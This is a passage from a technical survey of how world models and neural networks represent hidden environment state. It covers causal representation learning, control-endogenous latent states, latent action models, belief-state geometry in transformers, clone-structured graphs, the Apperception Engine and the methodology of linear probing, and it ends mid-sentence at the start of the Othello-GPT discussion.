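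### Using interventions to separate variables

Even when both margins are positive, the latent state may still be a rotated mixture of the true variables. Actions can sometimes remove this ambiguity, because an action often affects one variable but not another.

Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues (2022) give the example of a ball whose horizontal and vertical positions vary in the same Gaussian way. Any pair of perpendicular axes describes its motion equally well. But if someone sometimes intervenes on the horizontal position alone, only the horizontal axis accounts for all of the resulting change. Their model, *CITRIS*, is a variational autoencoder that uses this information. At each step it receives a list of the variables that someone intervened on, but not their new values, and it learns to assign each latent number to one variable or to none.

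If interventions always change two variables together, or never change either of them, a model may be unable to separate the two. An intervention may also affect only part of a variable. Suppose a ball moves within one of two boxes, and an intervention transfers it to the same relative position in the other box. The intervention affects which box the ball is in but not its position within the box. Lippe and colleagues call the affected part the minimal causal variable and prove that their method recovers it.

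A robot rarely comes with a list of the variables that each command affects, so *BISCUIT* (Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues, 2023) infers the list from the recorded actions. Its main assumption is that each variable behaves in only two ways, one when the agent interacts with it and one when the agent does not. Suppose touching either of two objects shifts its expected position by 1. Depending on what the agent touches, the expected positions are (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1), so each variable takes two values. After a rotation by 45 degrees, each coordinate takes three values: 0, 0.71 and 1.41 for the first, and −0.71, 0 and 0.71 for the second. A model that allows only two values per variable cannot use the rotated coordinates.

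A few different actions can be enough to identify many variables. With m actions, each variable has a pattern of m yes-or-no entries that records which actions affect it. Patterns that are all yes or all no are useless, and opposite patterns count as the same one, which leaves 2ᵐ⁻¹ − 1 usable patterns. Each variable needs its own pattern, so K variables need ⌊log₂ K⌋ + 2 actions, or eight actions for 100 variables. This count applies if an action affects the same variables in every state. The theorem also requires the effects to vary enough, for instance because the result of a collision depends on each object's earlier speed. Under these conditions, the method recovers every variable, though the variables may be in a different order and each may be changed by its own reversible transformation. Lippe and colleagues report that BISCUIT accurately identified the variables on three simulated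 datasets inspired by robotics.

Results on real equipment are less encouraging. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025) tested CITRIS on a simple physical system with known variables, and CITRIS failed to recover them. The study did not find the cause, but imperfections in the real data cannot fully explain the failure, because CITRIS also failed on synthetic images and measurements of the same system.

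### Keeping what the agent can control

Many agents do not need the whole environment state. A robot arm can ignore a television in the background, even though the full state includes whatever is on the screen.

Researchers often study this problem in a block Markov decision process, or block MDP. The environment has a finite number of hidden states, and each produces its own set of observations, with no overlap between the sets. A single observation therefore always determines the hidden state, which rules out aliasing. An exogenous block MDP splits the state into a controllable part s and a background part e:

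P(s′, e′ | s, a, e) = P(s′ | s, a) × P(e′ | e)

The background may change in complicated ways and depend on its distant past, but it neither affects the controllable part nor responds to the agent's actions. Under this strict definition, a pedestrian who might step in front of a car does not count as background.

Inverse-dynamics training, which helped LeWorldModel with textured backgrounds, gives the encoder no reason to keep information about the television, because the screen does not help to predict the agent's actions. But an encoder can keep enough information to predict the action between consecutive observations and still give different positions the same latent state. Suppose an agent moves left or right along a row of nine positions, numbered 0 to 8, and stays where it is if it pushes against an end wall. An encoder could label the positions 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2, which gives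 positions 0, 3 and 6 the same latent state. The change of label still shows whether the agent moved left or right. If the label stays the same, the agent pushed against a wall, and the label shows which wall because the two end positions have different labels.

AC-State, the method of Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, looks further ahead. Given two observations that are k steps apart, it predicts the first action between them:

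L = −ln P(aₜ | h(xₜ), h(xₜ₊ₖ); k)

The number of steps k varies from 1 to a maximum K. With k = 2, the encoder has to separate positions 0 and 3, because an agent at position 1 can reach position 3 in two steps only by first moving right, and position 0 only by first moving left and then pushing against the wall. Among the encoders with the lowest loss, AC-State searches for the one with the fewest latent states, which removes the background from the latent state. In practice, a penalty on the amount of information in the latent state approximates this search.

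The guarantee requires that the controllable part has finitely many states and changes deterministically, that the agent can reach every state from every other, and that the data cover all states and actions. The behaviour policy must also not depend on the background. If a human operator moved the arm in response to the television, the television would help to predict the actions, so the encoder would keep information about it.

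Lamb and colleagues tested AC-State on a real robot arm that moved between nine positions, surrounded by a television, flashing lights and moving toys. AC-State recovered the nine positions perfectly. An autoencoder merged positions that looked alike, while a one-step inverse model merged three that were far apart, as the theory predicts. In another test, the observation showed nine mazes, each with its own agent. AC-State, trained on one agent's actions, kept that agent's position and discarded the other eight mazes.

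*Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2024) identifies two errors in the guarantee. The original proof set K to the diameter D, the number of steps in the shortest route between the two states that are farthest apart. But to separate two states, the method needs a starting point from which the agent can reach both in the same number of steps, and that number can exceed D. In one four-state environment with D = 3, it is 4, so AC-State with K = 3 merges two states. If a common starting point exists, K = 2D² + D is always enough, which is 21 when D = 3.

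In periodic environments, there may be no such starting point. A knight on a chessboard changes the colour of its square with every move, so it can never reach a black square and a white square from the same place in the same number of moves. AC-State may then merge squares of different colours for any K. Levine and colleagues solve this by adding a transition model that predicts the next latent state:

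L = −ln P(aₜ | h(xₜ), h(xₜ₊ₖ); k) − ln P(h(xₜ₊₁) | h(xₜ), aₜ)

If the encoder merges two states that lead to different places, the transition model cannot predict the next latent state, and the loss rises. With unlimited data and a large enough K, every encoder with the lowest loss provably captures the controllable state correctly. Of these encoders, the one with the fewest latent states contains no unnecessary background information. The inverse model trains the encoder to keep information about the effects of actions, and the transition model trains it to keep the distinctions needed for prediction.

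### Learning from video without actions

Far more video exists without recorded actions than with them. In *Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning*, Misra, Saran and colleagues (2024) examine what a model can learn from such video before an agent uses the model to learn a task. They begin with block MDPs in which any noise is independent from frame to frame. They prove that two methods recover the hidden states, up to relabelling, from a manageable number of videos. One method predicts future frames, and the other learns to tell whether two frames come from the same video a given number of steps apart. The proof assumes that the videos cover all reachable states and that different states lead to different futures.

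Noise that is correlated over time, such as people walking past, changes the result. Suppose a video shows a grid of N × N identical mazes, one containing the agent and the others containing agents it does not control. Without actions, the video doesn't show which maze is the agent's, so the latent state must describe every maze to be certain of including the right one. With nine mazes of 20 positions each, an encoder that uses recorded actions needs 20 latent states, but one trained on video alone needs 20⁹, or 512 billion.

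The general theorem covers any encoder that learns only from video and then stays frozen. In the worst case, getting within ε of the best achievable reward takes more than 2^(1/(4ε) − 1) latent states, which is about 17 million for ε = 0.01. More video or more practice on the task cannot make up for having fewer states. The same environments are easy to learn with recorded actions.

Misra and colleagues point out that many environments are easier than the worst case. If the agent's state predicts the next frame better than anything else of the same size, a small encoder will keep it. Their experiments used a simple grid world and two versions of a first-person shooting game, with ten coloured diamonds drifting across the image. The diamonds were predictable distractors, which can also mislead JEPAs. The method that compared pairs of frames failed completely, probably because it could match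 the frames by the diamonds alone. Predicting future frames still worked, though much less well in the grid world. ACRO, which predicts recorded actions from pairs of frames, still did well.

### Inferring the missing actions

Latent action models try to fill in the missing actions. An inverse model looks at two consecutive frames and computes a short code u, the latent action. A forward model then predicts the second frame from the first frame and u:

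u = ψ(xₜ, xₜ₊₁)

x̂ₜ₊₁ = φ(xₜ, u)

Training minimises the error in the predicted frame. The code has to be short, since otherwise it could contain the whole second frame. LAPO, which Schmidt and Jiang introduced in 2023, uses this design, and Genie uses a similar one with a limited set of discrete codes. Genie feeds its codes to a world model that generates the next frames. The codes can also serve as labels for training a policy, and a few recordings with real actions can then be used to match the codes to commands.

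A latent action describes whatever changed between frames, whether or not the agent caused it. *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* (Zhang, Pearce and colleagues, 2025) analyses a linear model in which each change is the sum of the agent's effect and other changes. If neither is related to the current observation, training is equivalent to principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. For example, suppose the agent's movements have a variance of 1, camera shake has a variance of 4, and the latent action is a single number. Storing the shake leaves an error of 1, while storing the movements leaves an error of 4, so the latent action records the shake.

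Their simulations followed this pattern. Independent noise in every observed number did little harm. The model captured the main agent's actions first when other agents caused changes half as large as the main agent's. When the other agents' changes were twice as large as the main agent's, the model captured those changes first, and no code length gave a latent action free of them.

The latent action also depends on the behaviour policy. If the cart's controller always plays a = −0.4s, the forward model can predict 0.7s without a latent action, so u does not need to contain anything about the motor. The latent action tends to capture only the part of the action that the model cannot predict from the current observation. Zhang, Pearce and colleagues found that it contained less information about the true action as the policy became more deterministic. They conclude that expert demonstrations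 may not be enough and that training may need more exploratory data.

Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) describe a further problem, future leakage, in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*. The forward model has to predict the new background as well as the agent, and the latent action is its only source of information about unexpected background changes. They prove that, in the linear case, if the background noise affects every direction of the observation, the latent action in an optimal model always depends on the next background.

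One test checked for leakage, where a latent action carries the next frame's appearance as well as the movement. It used LAPA, a latent action model for robots, with real robot videos and edited copies in which a different robot made the same movements. The model computed a latent action from an original frame and the next frame of the edited copy, then applied it to the original frame. If the latent action had described only the movement, the output would have shown the original robot in its new position. Instead, it resembled the edited frame. Image accuracy was 7.3 decibels below that of normal prediction when measured against the original next frame, but only 1.9 decibels below the model's normal accuracy on edited video when measured against the edited frame. The latent action therefore contained much of the next frame's appearance. However, replacing the robot between frames is an extreme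 change, so the test does not show how much leakage harms predictions on ordinary video.

A few real action labels can help. In simulations by Zhang, Pearce and colleagues, labelling 1 per cent of the data was enough for the model to learn the agent's actions, even when other agents caused larger changes. *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (2025) reports a similar result for simulated robots in front of distracting backgrounds. In that setting, LAPO did worse than simpler methods trained only on the labelled data, but it improved considerably when it used the same labels while learning the latent actions. Lee and colleagues explain the benefit by showing that this supervision makes latent actions more consistent across backgrounds. Another remedy is to start from an image encoder that responds less to background changes.

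### Adding robot data to video pretraining

Meta's V-JEPA 2 first trains an encoder on a large collection of video without recorded actions, and does not infer the actions. A second stage trains V-JEPA 2-AC, an action-conditioned version, on a small amount of robot data with recorded actions to predict how each action changes the latent state. The survey *World Models* cites V-JEPA 2 as evidence that large-scale pretraining without labels can support robot planning. Dreamer 4 also needed recorded actions for only a small part of its video, although it learned from a single game.

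This division of labour fits the theory reasonably well. The lower bound of Misra and colleagues applies to compact encoders, but a large encoder may be able to represent both the robot and its surroundings. The robot data can then show which parts of the latent state respond to commands, but they cannot restore a variable that pretraining discarded unless the second stage also changes the encoder.

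Whether the second stage has enough robot data depends on how varied the actions are as well as on the number of hours. People often collect this data by steering the robot through a task, and a skilled operator tends to respond to the same situation in the same way. According to the analysis by Zhang, Guan and colleagues, a model trained on such recordings could predict the operator's movements accurately and still be wrong about the other actions a planner has to consider.

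## Discrete hidden states: beliefs, maps and rules

In the block MDPs of the previous section, each observation belongs to a single hidden state. Many environments instead have aliasing, where one observation fits several hidden states. In an office building with identical corridors, for example, one camera image fits several places, so a robot needs its earlier images and movements to work out where it is. If the hidden states are discrete and few, researchers can calculate the ideal latent state for every history and compare a trained network's latent state with it.

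### Hidden Markov models and beliefs

A hidden Markov model has a finite set of states that an observer cannot see. At each step it emits a visible symbol and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on its present state. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses a small example called the Zero-One-Random process, which repeatedly produces a 0, then a 1, then a random bit. State S0 always emits 0 and moves to S1. State S1 always emits 1 and moves to SR, which emits 0 or 1 with equal probability and moves back to S0. The symbols are aliased, since a 1 can come from either S1 or SR.

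The best an observer can do is to keep a belief state b, which assigns a probability b(i) to each hidden state i. When a symbol x arrives, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(j) = Σᵢ b(i) P(x, j | i) / P(x)

Here P(x, j | i) is the probability that state i emits x and moves to state j, and P(x) is the sum of the numerator over all j.

Suppose the observer starts with a belief of 1/3 in each state and sees a 1. S1 always emits 1 and moves to SR, so it contributes 1/3 to SR. SR emits 1 half the time and moves to S0, so it contributes 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 to S0. S0 cannot emit a 1, so it contributes nothing. The contributions add up to 1/2, and dividing each by this total gives beliefs of 1/3 in S0, 0 in S1 and 2/3 in SR.

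| Symbols seen | S0 | S1 | SR | Chance that the next is 1 | Chance that the next two are 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The observer knows the state for certain after at most three symbols. Before then, different beliefs can give the same probabilities for the next symbol, as three of the rows do, but different probabilities for the symbols after it.

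Training a network only to predict the next symbol favours keeping such beliefs apart, because the difference between them will affect a later prediction. A theorem shows that a recurrent network that predicts the next symbol as well as possible must retain everything in the past that bears on the whole future. The theorem does not apply directly to transformers, because they can look back at earlier symbols, so Shai and colleagues tested whether transformers also keep such beliefs apart.

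### Finding beliefs inside a network

They trained a small transformer with four layers, a context of ten symbols and 64 numbers at each position. These numbers form the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to. For every input sequence, they recorded the vector a and calculated the correct belief b. They then looked for a matrix W and a constant c that minimise the squared error in

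b ≈ Wa + c

This is a linear probe whose target is a whole probability distribution.

The main test used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three symbols. At each step, the state stays the same with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. The symbol then matches the new state with probability 0.85. An observer who starts out thinking the three states equally likely and sees A gives them probabilities of 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075. A second A raises the first probability to 0.97, while a B changes the three to about 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05. The observer never becomes certain, and new histories keep producing new beliefs. These beliefs form a fractal when plotted in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state, because each symbol maps the whole pattern onto a smaller, distorted copy of itself.

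The same fractal appeared in a two-dimensional slice of the transformer's final layer. A flexible enough fit can find patterns that are not there, so Shai and colleagues ran several controls. Fitting the probe to 20 per cent of the data and testing it on the rest gave a similar error. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the probe mapped everything to the centre of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, and the probe's error fell as the network's predictions improved.

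In Mess3, the next-symbol probabilities determine the belief exactly, so the process cannot be used to show that the network keeps more than it needs for its next prediction. A second process, Random-Random-XOR, can be used for this. It emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. An observer can hold 36 different beliefs about this process, many of which give the same odds for the next symbol. Shai and colleagues compared the distances between the beliefs a probe read from the network with the distances between the correct beliefs, and obtained an R² of 0.95. Using the distances between next-symbol predictions instead gave an R² of only 0.31.

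The probe had to read all four layers together to achieve this. The final layer alone did not contain the beliefs, probably because it only has to produce the next prediction and can discard other information. Someone who probed only that layer would have wrongly concluded that the network did not track the hidden state.

These results show that the information is present in a simple, linear form, but the experiments did not test whether the network uses it to carry out Bayesian updates. Good prediction does not require this form. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-picked weights that solves Random-Random-XOR perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. The processes also had only three to five hidden states.

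### Beliefs about several things at once

Belief states become unwieldy when an environment has many parts. Five independent machines with three states each have 3⁵ = 243 joint states, so a belief over all of them needs 242 numbers (one fewer than the number of states, because the probabilities sum to 1). If the machines remain independent given what the observer has seen, the joint belief is the product of five separate beliefs. Each needs two numbers, which makes 10 in total.

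Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether a transformer tracks parallel processes with one joint belief or a separate belief for each. They ran five processes, each with a belief that takes two numbers to describe, and merged their outputs into a single symbol from a vocabulary of 432, so nothing in the data marked the five parts. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the network's activations, whereas the joint belief would have needed 135. Each process occupied its own roughly two-dimensional part of the activation space, nearly at right angles to the others. Larger networks gave similar results, even though they had ample room for the joint belief.

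In a further experiment, the researchers replaced some of the symbols with random ones. Each symbol then carried evidence about all five processes or about none, and an observer could not tell which, so its beliefs about the processes became correlated. Storing these beliefs separately loses information. Even so, the networks first used about 10 dimensions, within a few hundred training steps. They expanded only later, when the noise was strong enough for the lost information to noticeably worsen their predictions. A model trained too briefly may therefore treat related parts of its environment as independent.

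Recurrent networks, especially wide ones, gave less clear results. In all these processes, as in Mess3, the probabilities of each part's next output determine the belief about that part. The experiments therefore show how the network arranges its predictions, but they cannot distinguish beliefs from next-symbol probabilities.

Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, extend the analysis to agents that respond to one another. They prove that when a model sees every agent's actions, its beliefs about the agents stay separate if they started separate. In one test, three to five simulated agents passed messages around a ring. Separate beliefs need 8 numbers per agent, while a joint belief about N agents needs 9ᴺ − 1. The number of dimensions the transformers used was within one of the number needed for separate beliefs.

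Ehrlich and colleagues also replaced the part of the activations that encoded one agent's belief with the belief from a different history. In a two-agent system, this moved the transformer's predictions about 98 per cent of the way to those implied by the new belief, but the replacement was less effective for some other processes.

Hiding one agent's actions from the training data increased the ideal belief from 8 dimensions to about 22. In the trained transformers, the number of dimensions needed to explain 95 per cent of the variance rose from 16 to 27 on average, and rose in all ten matched comparisons. Leaving actions out of a recording can therefore make the hidden state harder to represent, even though there is less data.

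### Beliefs about a process met for the first time

The networks described so far were trained on the process they later had to track. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead gave pretrained language models sequences of 20,000 letters from unfamiliar hidden Markov models, with no further training. They tested six open models on 40 such processes, 30 of them newly designed. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that point, linear probes recovered the beliefs with a peak R² of 0.83 to 0.99.

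A language model has to infer the rules of the process and its current state at the same time, and the second task resembles what a robot faces in a new building. The models do this less well than the high R² suggests. The predictions of the main model, Qwen3.5-9B, were typically about as accurate as those of a simple predictor that uses only the last three to five letters. Sequences in which each letter depended at most on the one before also gave high probe scores in three of the four families of processes, so part of the score seems to come from a general record of recent letters, although the full sequences still scored higher for most processes.

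Balcells and colleagues then overwrote the encoded belief at the last ten positions. The models' predictions shifted towards those implied by the inserted belief, most reliably when the researchers made the change in the last third of the layers. Inserting a random belief had no such effect. Every belief contains a next-letter prediction, and that part alone could explain the shift. It remains unresolved whether the models use the rest of the belief for later predictions.

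### A compact state with no classical counterpart

Most of the experiments described so far used data from finite hidden Markov models. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, studied processes that no finite hidden Markov model can generate. One of them, the Bloch Walk, emits four symbols, and a single qubit, the basic unit of quantum memory, is enough to produce it. (Two of the five parallel processes in the experiments on factored beliefs were Bloch Walks.) The observer's state is a point (u, v) inside a circle of radius 1. With the settings in their experiments, the chances of the four symbols work out at

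P(0) = (1 + 0.275v)/4, P(1) = (1 − 0.275v)/4

P(2) = (1 + 0.275u)/4, P(3) = (1 − 0.275u)/4

and seeing a 0 changes the point to

v′ = (v + 0.275)/(1 + 0.275v)

u′ = −0.96u/(1 + 0.275v)

The other symbols have similar rules. An observer who starts at the centre and sees two 0s moves first to v = 0.275 and then to v = 0.51, which makes a further 0 more likely.

Two numbers are therefore enough to predict the process perfectly, but they are not probabilities of hidden states, and they can be negative. Any belief over a finite list of states is a mixture of beliefs that are each certain of one state, so the set of possible beliefs has a finite number of corners. A disc has no corners, so a classical model would need infinitely many states to reproduce it. Neither the data nor the network is physically quantum. An ordinary network can follow these rules, to within rounding error, because its activations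 are continuous numbers.

Transformers and several kinds of recurrent network learned the disc from next-symbol prediction alone. Riechers and colleagues compared the angles between states in the trained networks with those in the exact solution and found an R² of at least 0.99. The beliefs of a classical approximation that remembers three symbols gave an R² of only 0.42 to 0.56. The networks also learned the Moon process, which no finite quantum system can generate, although three numbers are enough to describe its state. Both comparisons covered only one kind of classical approximation, so another kind could fit better.

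These results complicate the idea of a "true state", because different sets of hidden states can generate exactly the same observations, and no finite set can generate those of the Bloch Walk. A network trained only on the observations therefore cannot identify the mechanism that produced them. The freely swinging pendulum had the same ambiguity, since many different matrices produced identical recordings. The data do determine which histories lead to the same predictions and how the predictions for different histories are related. Riechers and colleagues argue that the most compact geometry of beliefs depends only on the process, not on the mechanism that generated it, and is unique up to a linear transformation.

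In a simulator, the programmer's variables are a convenient reference, though another programmer could have written different code with the same output. In a real building, a floor plan defines the places, but it comes from outside the sensor data. Saying that a network has recovered the true state therefore means either that it has recovered the predictive state or that its states match a description someone chose on other grounds.

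### Defining the state by its predictions

Predictive state representations avoid the ambiguity by leaving out hidden states. Littman, Sutton and Singh introduced them in *Predictive Representations of State* (2001). The state is a list of probabilities, each for a possible future sequence of observations, called a test. In an environment with actions, a test also specifies the actions. For example, one probability might be how likely the agent is to see a door if it turns left and then walks forward.

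Three tests are enough for the Zero-One-Random process, namely that the next two symbols will be 0 and 1, 1 and 1, or 0 and 0. Their probabilities equal the belief in S0, half the belief in S1 and half the belief in SR, so they contain the same information as the belief state. They can also be updated without mentioning hidden states. After a 1 arrives,

new P(01) = P(00)/P(1)

new P(00) = P(11)/P(1)

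new P(11) = 0

where P(1) = 1 − P(01) − P(00). At the start, the tests have probabilities of 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6. After a 1, the probabilities of 01 and 00 are both 1/3, which agrees with the beliefs calculated earlier.

A predictive state representation never needs more tests than a hidden Markov model of the same process has states, and it can need fewer. It can also represent the Bloch Walk, whose two coordinates are linear functions of the symbol probabilities. Each entry in the state is a prediction that later observations can check. However, the entries describe future sensor readings instead of things in the environment, so a person who wants a robot to go to the kitchen would have to express "in the kitchen" as a pattern of expected observations.

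### Clone-structured graphs

Other methods produce an explicit map that a person can inspect. *Clone-structured graph representations enable flexible learning and vicarious evaluation of cognitive maps* (George, Rikhye and colleagues, 2021) uses a restricted hidden Markov model. Each observation has a fixed set of hidden states, called clones, that emit only that observation. A robot might have ten clones for "white corridor", each standing for a different corridor. Since the link between states and observations is fixed in advance, the model learns only the transitions between states.

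A model with two clones per symbol can represent the Zero-One-Random process. The "a" clones stand for the fixed symbols and the "b" clones for the random bit. Clone 0a always leads to 1a, which leads to 0b or 1b with equal probability, and both of these lead back to 0a. This model generates the same sequences as the original but has four states instead of three.

Learning uses expectation-maximisation, a standard method for hidden Markov models:

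1. The algorithm assigns clones to each observation and starts with random transition probabilities.
2. Using these probabilities and the whole recording, it calculates how likely each pair of successive clones is at every step.
3. It adds up these values to estimate how often each clone leads to each other clone under each action, and resets the transition probabilities to match.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the recording stops becoming more probable.

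The restriction also saves computation. With 50 observations and ten clones each, there are 500 hidden states and 250,000 possible pairs of current and next states. At any step, only ten clones fit the current observation and ten fit the next, which leaves 100 pairs to consider. After training, the clones in use form the nodes of a graph, with actions as the links between them. A planner can search this graph for a route.

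George and colleagues showed that the method recovers the layout of simulated rooms from random walks, even when many places look the same. The model can join separately recorded walks through two overlapping rooms into one map and plan routes that neither recording contains. It can also reuse the layout of one room in another by keeping the transitions and relearning only what each place looks like. In a task with a reward after several identical laps of a track, different clones came to represent the same place on different laps, so the hidden state included the lap count as well as the location.

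Some cells in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, behave similarly. Many hippocampal neurons fire at particular places, but some, called splitter cells, fire at a place only when the animal is heading for a particular destination. Raju, Guntupalli and colleagues (2024), in *Space is a latent sequence*, argue that such cells look anomalous only if one assumes the hippocampus represents space directly. In their account, the hippocampus learns sequences, and a map of space emerges from them, as it does in a clone-structured graph.

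*Learning produces an orthogonalized state machine in the hippocampus* (Sun, Winnubst and colleagues, 2025) compared the model with recordings from thousands of neurons as mice learned to collect rewards on two slightly different virtual tracks. At first, neural activity was very similar at places that looked alike. As the mice learned, it separated into distinct patterns for different task states. A clone-structured graph reproduced both the final patterns and the order in which they separated, while several standard neural networks did not do so naturally. This supports the idea that animals infer hidden states from context. It does not show that the brain uses expectation-maximisation, because other learning rules could produce the same sequence of changes.

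The method needs discrete observations, so camera images have to be sorted into categories first. The user also has to set the number of clones, and training can get stuck on a poor map. The size of the graph is a more basic limit. To track a robot's location in a building with 100 places, along with ten doors that may each be open or closed, the graph would need 100 × 2¹⁰, or 102,400, states because it cannot store the doors separately. Transformers avoided this growth in the experiments on factored beliefs.

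### The Apperception Engine

A theory made of objects and rules can describe such a building compactly, because one rule about doors applies to all ten. In *Making sense of sensory input*, Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2019) built the Apperception Engine, a program that searches for such theories. It receives a series of readings such as "sensor a is on", some of which may be missing, and constraints such as "every sensor is either on or off".

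A theory consists of a list of objects and attributes, a set of initial facts, a set of rules and a set of constraints. Some rules derive facts about the present moment, and others determine what will be true at the next step. A fact stays true until a new one contradicts it. The theory has to reproduce every reading and also meet four conditions of unity:

- Chains of relations connect all the objects.
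- Every attribute and relation appears in a constraint.
- Every state satisfies the constraints.
- Causal rules link each state to the next.

Many theories can meet these conditions for the same data. In one example, two sensors each repeat a cycle of two steps on and one step off, with one sensor a step behind the other. Evans and colleagues give three theories and measure the complexity of each by counting its facts and rule components.

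| Hidden part of the theory | Explanation of the changes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Three internal states for each sensor | Each sensor steps through its own cycle | 16 |
| A third, unseen sensor | The three sensors form a ring and pass their values along | 12 |
| Three unseen cells, two black and one white | The sensors move from cell to cell and are on in the black ones | 17 |

All three give the same predictions for the visible sensors, so the data are consistent with either an extra sensor or a set of coloured cells. The engine selects the ring because it is the simplest of the three, but the simplest theory need not describe the actual mechanism.

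The search runs as follows:

1. The program generates a template, which limits the numbers of objects, attributes, variables and rules.
2. It translates the readings, the unity conditions and the template into a logic problem.
3. A general-purpose solver finds the cheapest theory that fits the template, if there is one.
4. The program keeps the best theory so far and moves on to a larger template until time runs out.

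It cannot stop at the first success, because a larger template sometimes permits a cheaper theory.

Evans and colleagues tested the engine on five types of problem, with a four-hour limit. They counted a prediction as correct only if every hidden reading was right.

| Problem | Tasks | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Rows of cells that switch on and off according to their neighbours | 256 | 97.3% |
| Drum rhythms and nursery tunes | 30 | 73.3% |
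| Letter sequences from intelligence tests | 30 | 76.7% |
| Combining light and touch sensors | 20 | 85.0% |
| Objects that pass behind one another | 20 | 90.0% |

In the first problem, the engine was not told which cells were neighbours and had to invent the spatial relation itself. Evans and colleagues describe its results on the letter sequences as human-level. Neural networks did much worse on all five problems, but each had to learn from a single short sequence, which networks do poorly. The comparison therefore shows how little data the engine needs, but does not show that networks cannot learn such rules from more data.

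Some unity conditions matter more than others. Without the requirement that every attribute appear in a constraint, accuracy on the first three problems fell to between 0 and 7 per cent, because old facts then never stopped being true. Dropping the requirement that all objects be connected lowered accuracy by at most a few percentage points. Choosing the first theory found instead of the simplest reduced accuracy on the rhythms and tunes from 73 to 57 per cent and made little difference elsewhere.

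A single false reading is enough to make the basic version add extra hidden attributes to explain it. A second version allows mismatches but penalises them. It reached 88 per cent accuracy on ten simple sequences when 30 per cent of the readings were wrong, but on clean data it needed about 30 time steps to find a pattern that the basic version found in ten.

The engine also assumes a deterministic environment and does not handle actions, although Evans and colleagues expect that actions would not be difficult to add. Scaling it up is harder, because to apply a rule, the solver has to consider every way of assigning objects to the rule's variables. With 11 objects, a rule with three variables has 1,331 possible assignments, and one with six has about 1.8 million. The test sequences held fewer than 300 bits each, already divided into symbols, far less than a single colour frame of the filmed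 pendulum.

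## Which environment variables a latent state holds and uses

The Apperception Engine produces a list of objects and rules, so a person can see which hidden things its theory contains. A neural world model's latent state is a list of unnamed numbers. Researchers need separate tests for whether the state contains a particular variable, such as an object's mass, and whether the model's predictions depend on that variable, because a model can pass either test and fail the other.

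### What a probe score can hide

A large enough probe can compute a variable itself, as it could from two raw frames of the pendulum. To measure this effect, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to identify each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language network. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained the same probes on these labels. ELMo could not have learned the random labels, so a probe could only memorise them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

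| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Non-linear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Non-linear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes predict the real labels equally well, but the large non-linear probe predicts meaningless labels almost as well. Its high accuracy on the real labels is therefore weak evidence about what ELMo encodes.

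For continuous variables, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffles the true values among the examples, trains the probe on them again, and reports

1 − (error on true values) / (error on shuffled values)

If a velocity probe has an error of 0.1 on the true values and 0.5 on shuffled ones, it scores 0.8.

Shuffling across the whole dataset can still fail to expose a shortcut. Suppose every recording shows a cart starting on the left and rolling to the right. Even if the latent state only tracked the time since the start, a probe could use it to predict the cart's position fairly well and would easily beat the shuffled control. Shuffling positions only among frames from the same time step fixes this. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this kind of control on language models, shuffling labels only among states at the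 same position in a chain of reasoning.

Researchers also have to test the probe on episodes left out of its training data. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a random split of frames would put near-copies of the training examples into the test set. The problem is worse for a variable that stays constant within an episode, such as an object's mass, because the probe could learn to identify the episode and output the mass memorised for it.

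A probe may score low because the latent state lost the variable, because it stored the variable in a form the probe cannot read, or because the sensors never recorded it. For example, no probe can recover the weight of a closed box from a photograph of it. To check the sensors, researchers can train a separate network to predict the variable directly from the raw observations. If this network does well and the probe does badly, the observations contained the information, but the latent state either lost it or stored it in a form the probe cannot read. If both do badly, the low probe score is weak evidence about the world model.

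### Editing the representation in Othello-GPT

Even a well-controlled probe only finds a correlation between a network's representation and a variable. To test whether the network uses the variable, researchers edit the representation and see how the output changes, as in the experiments that replaced one belief with another. The best-known test of this kind used Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on the board game Othello, in which players capture discs by enclosing them.

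In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a GPT model to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The model received only the names of squares, such as A4, and never saw a board or the rules. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. They also trained a version on data that left out every game starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent, so memorised games cannot explain the result.

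Non-linear probes identified whether each square was empty, black or white with an error as low as 1.7 per cent, compared with about 26 per cent on an untrained copy of the network. Li and colleagues then edited the board that the probes had found:

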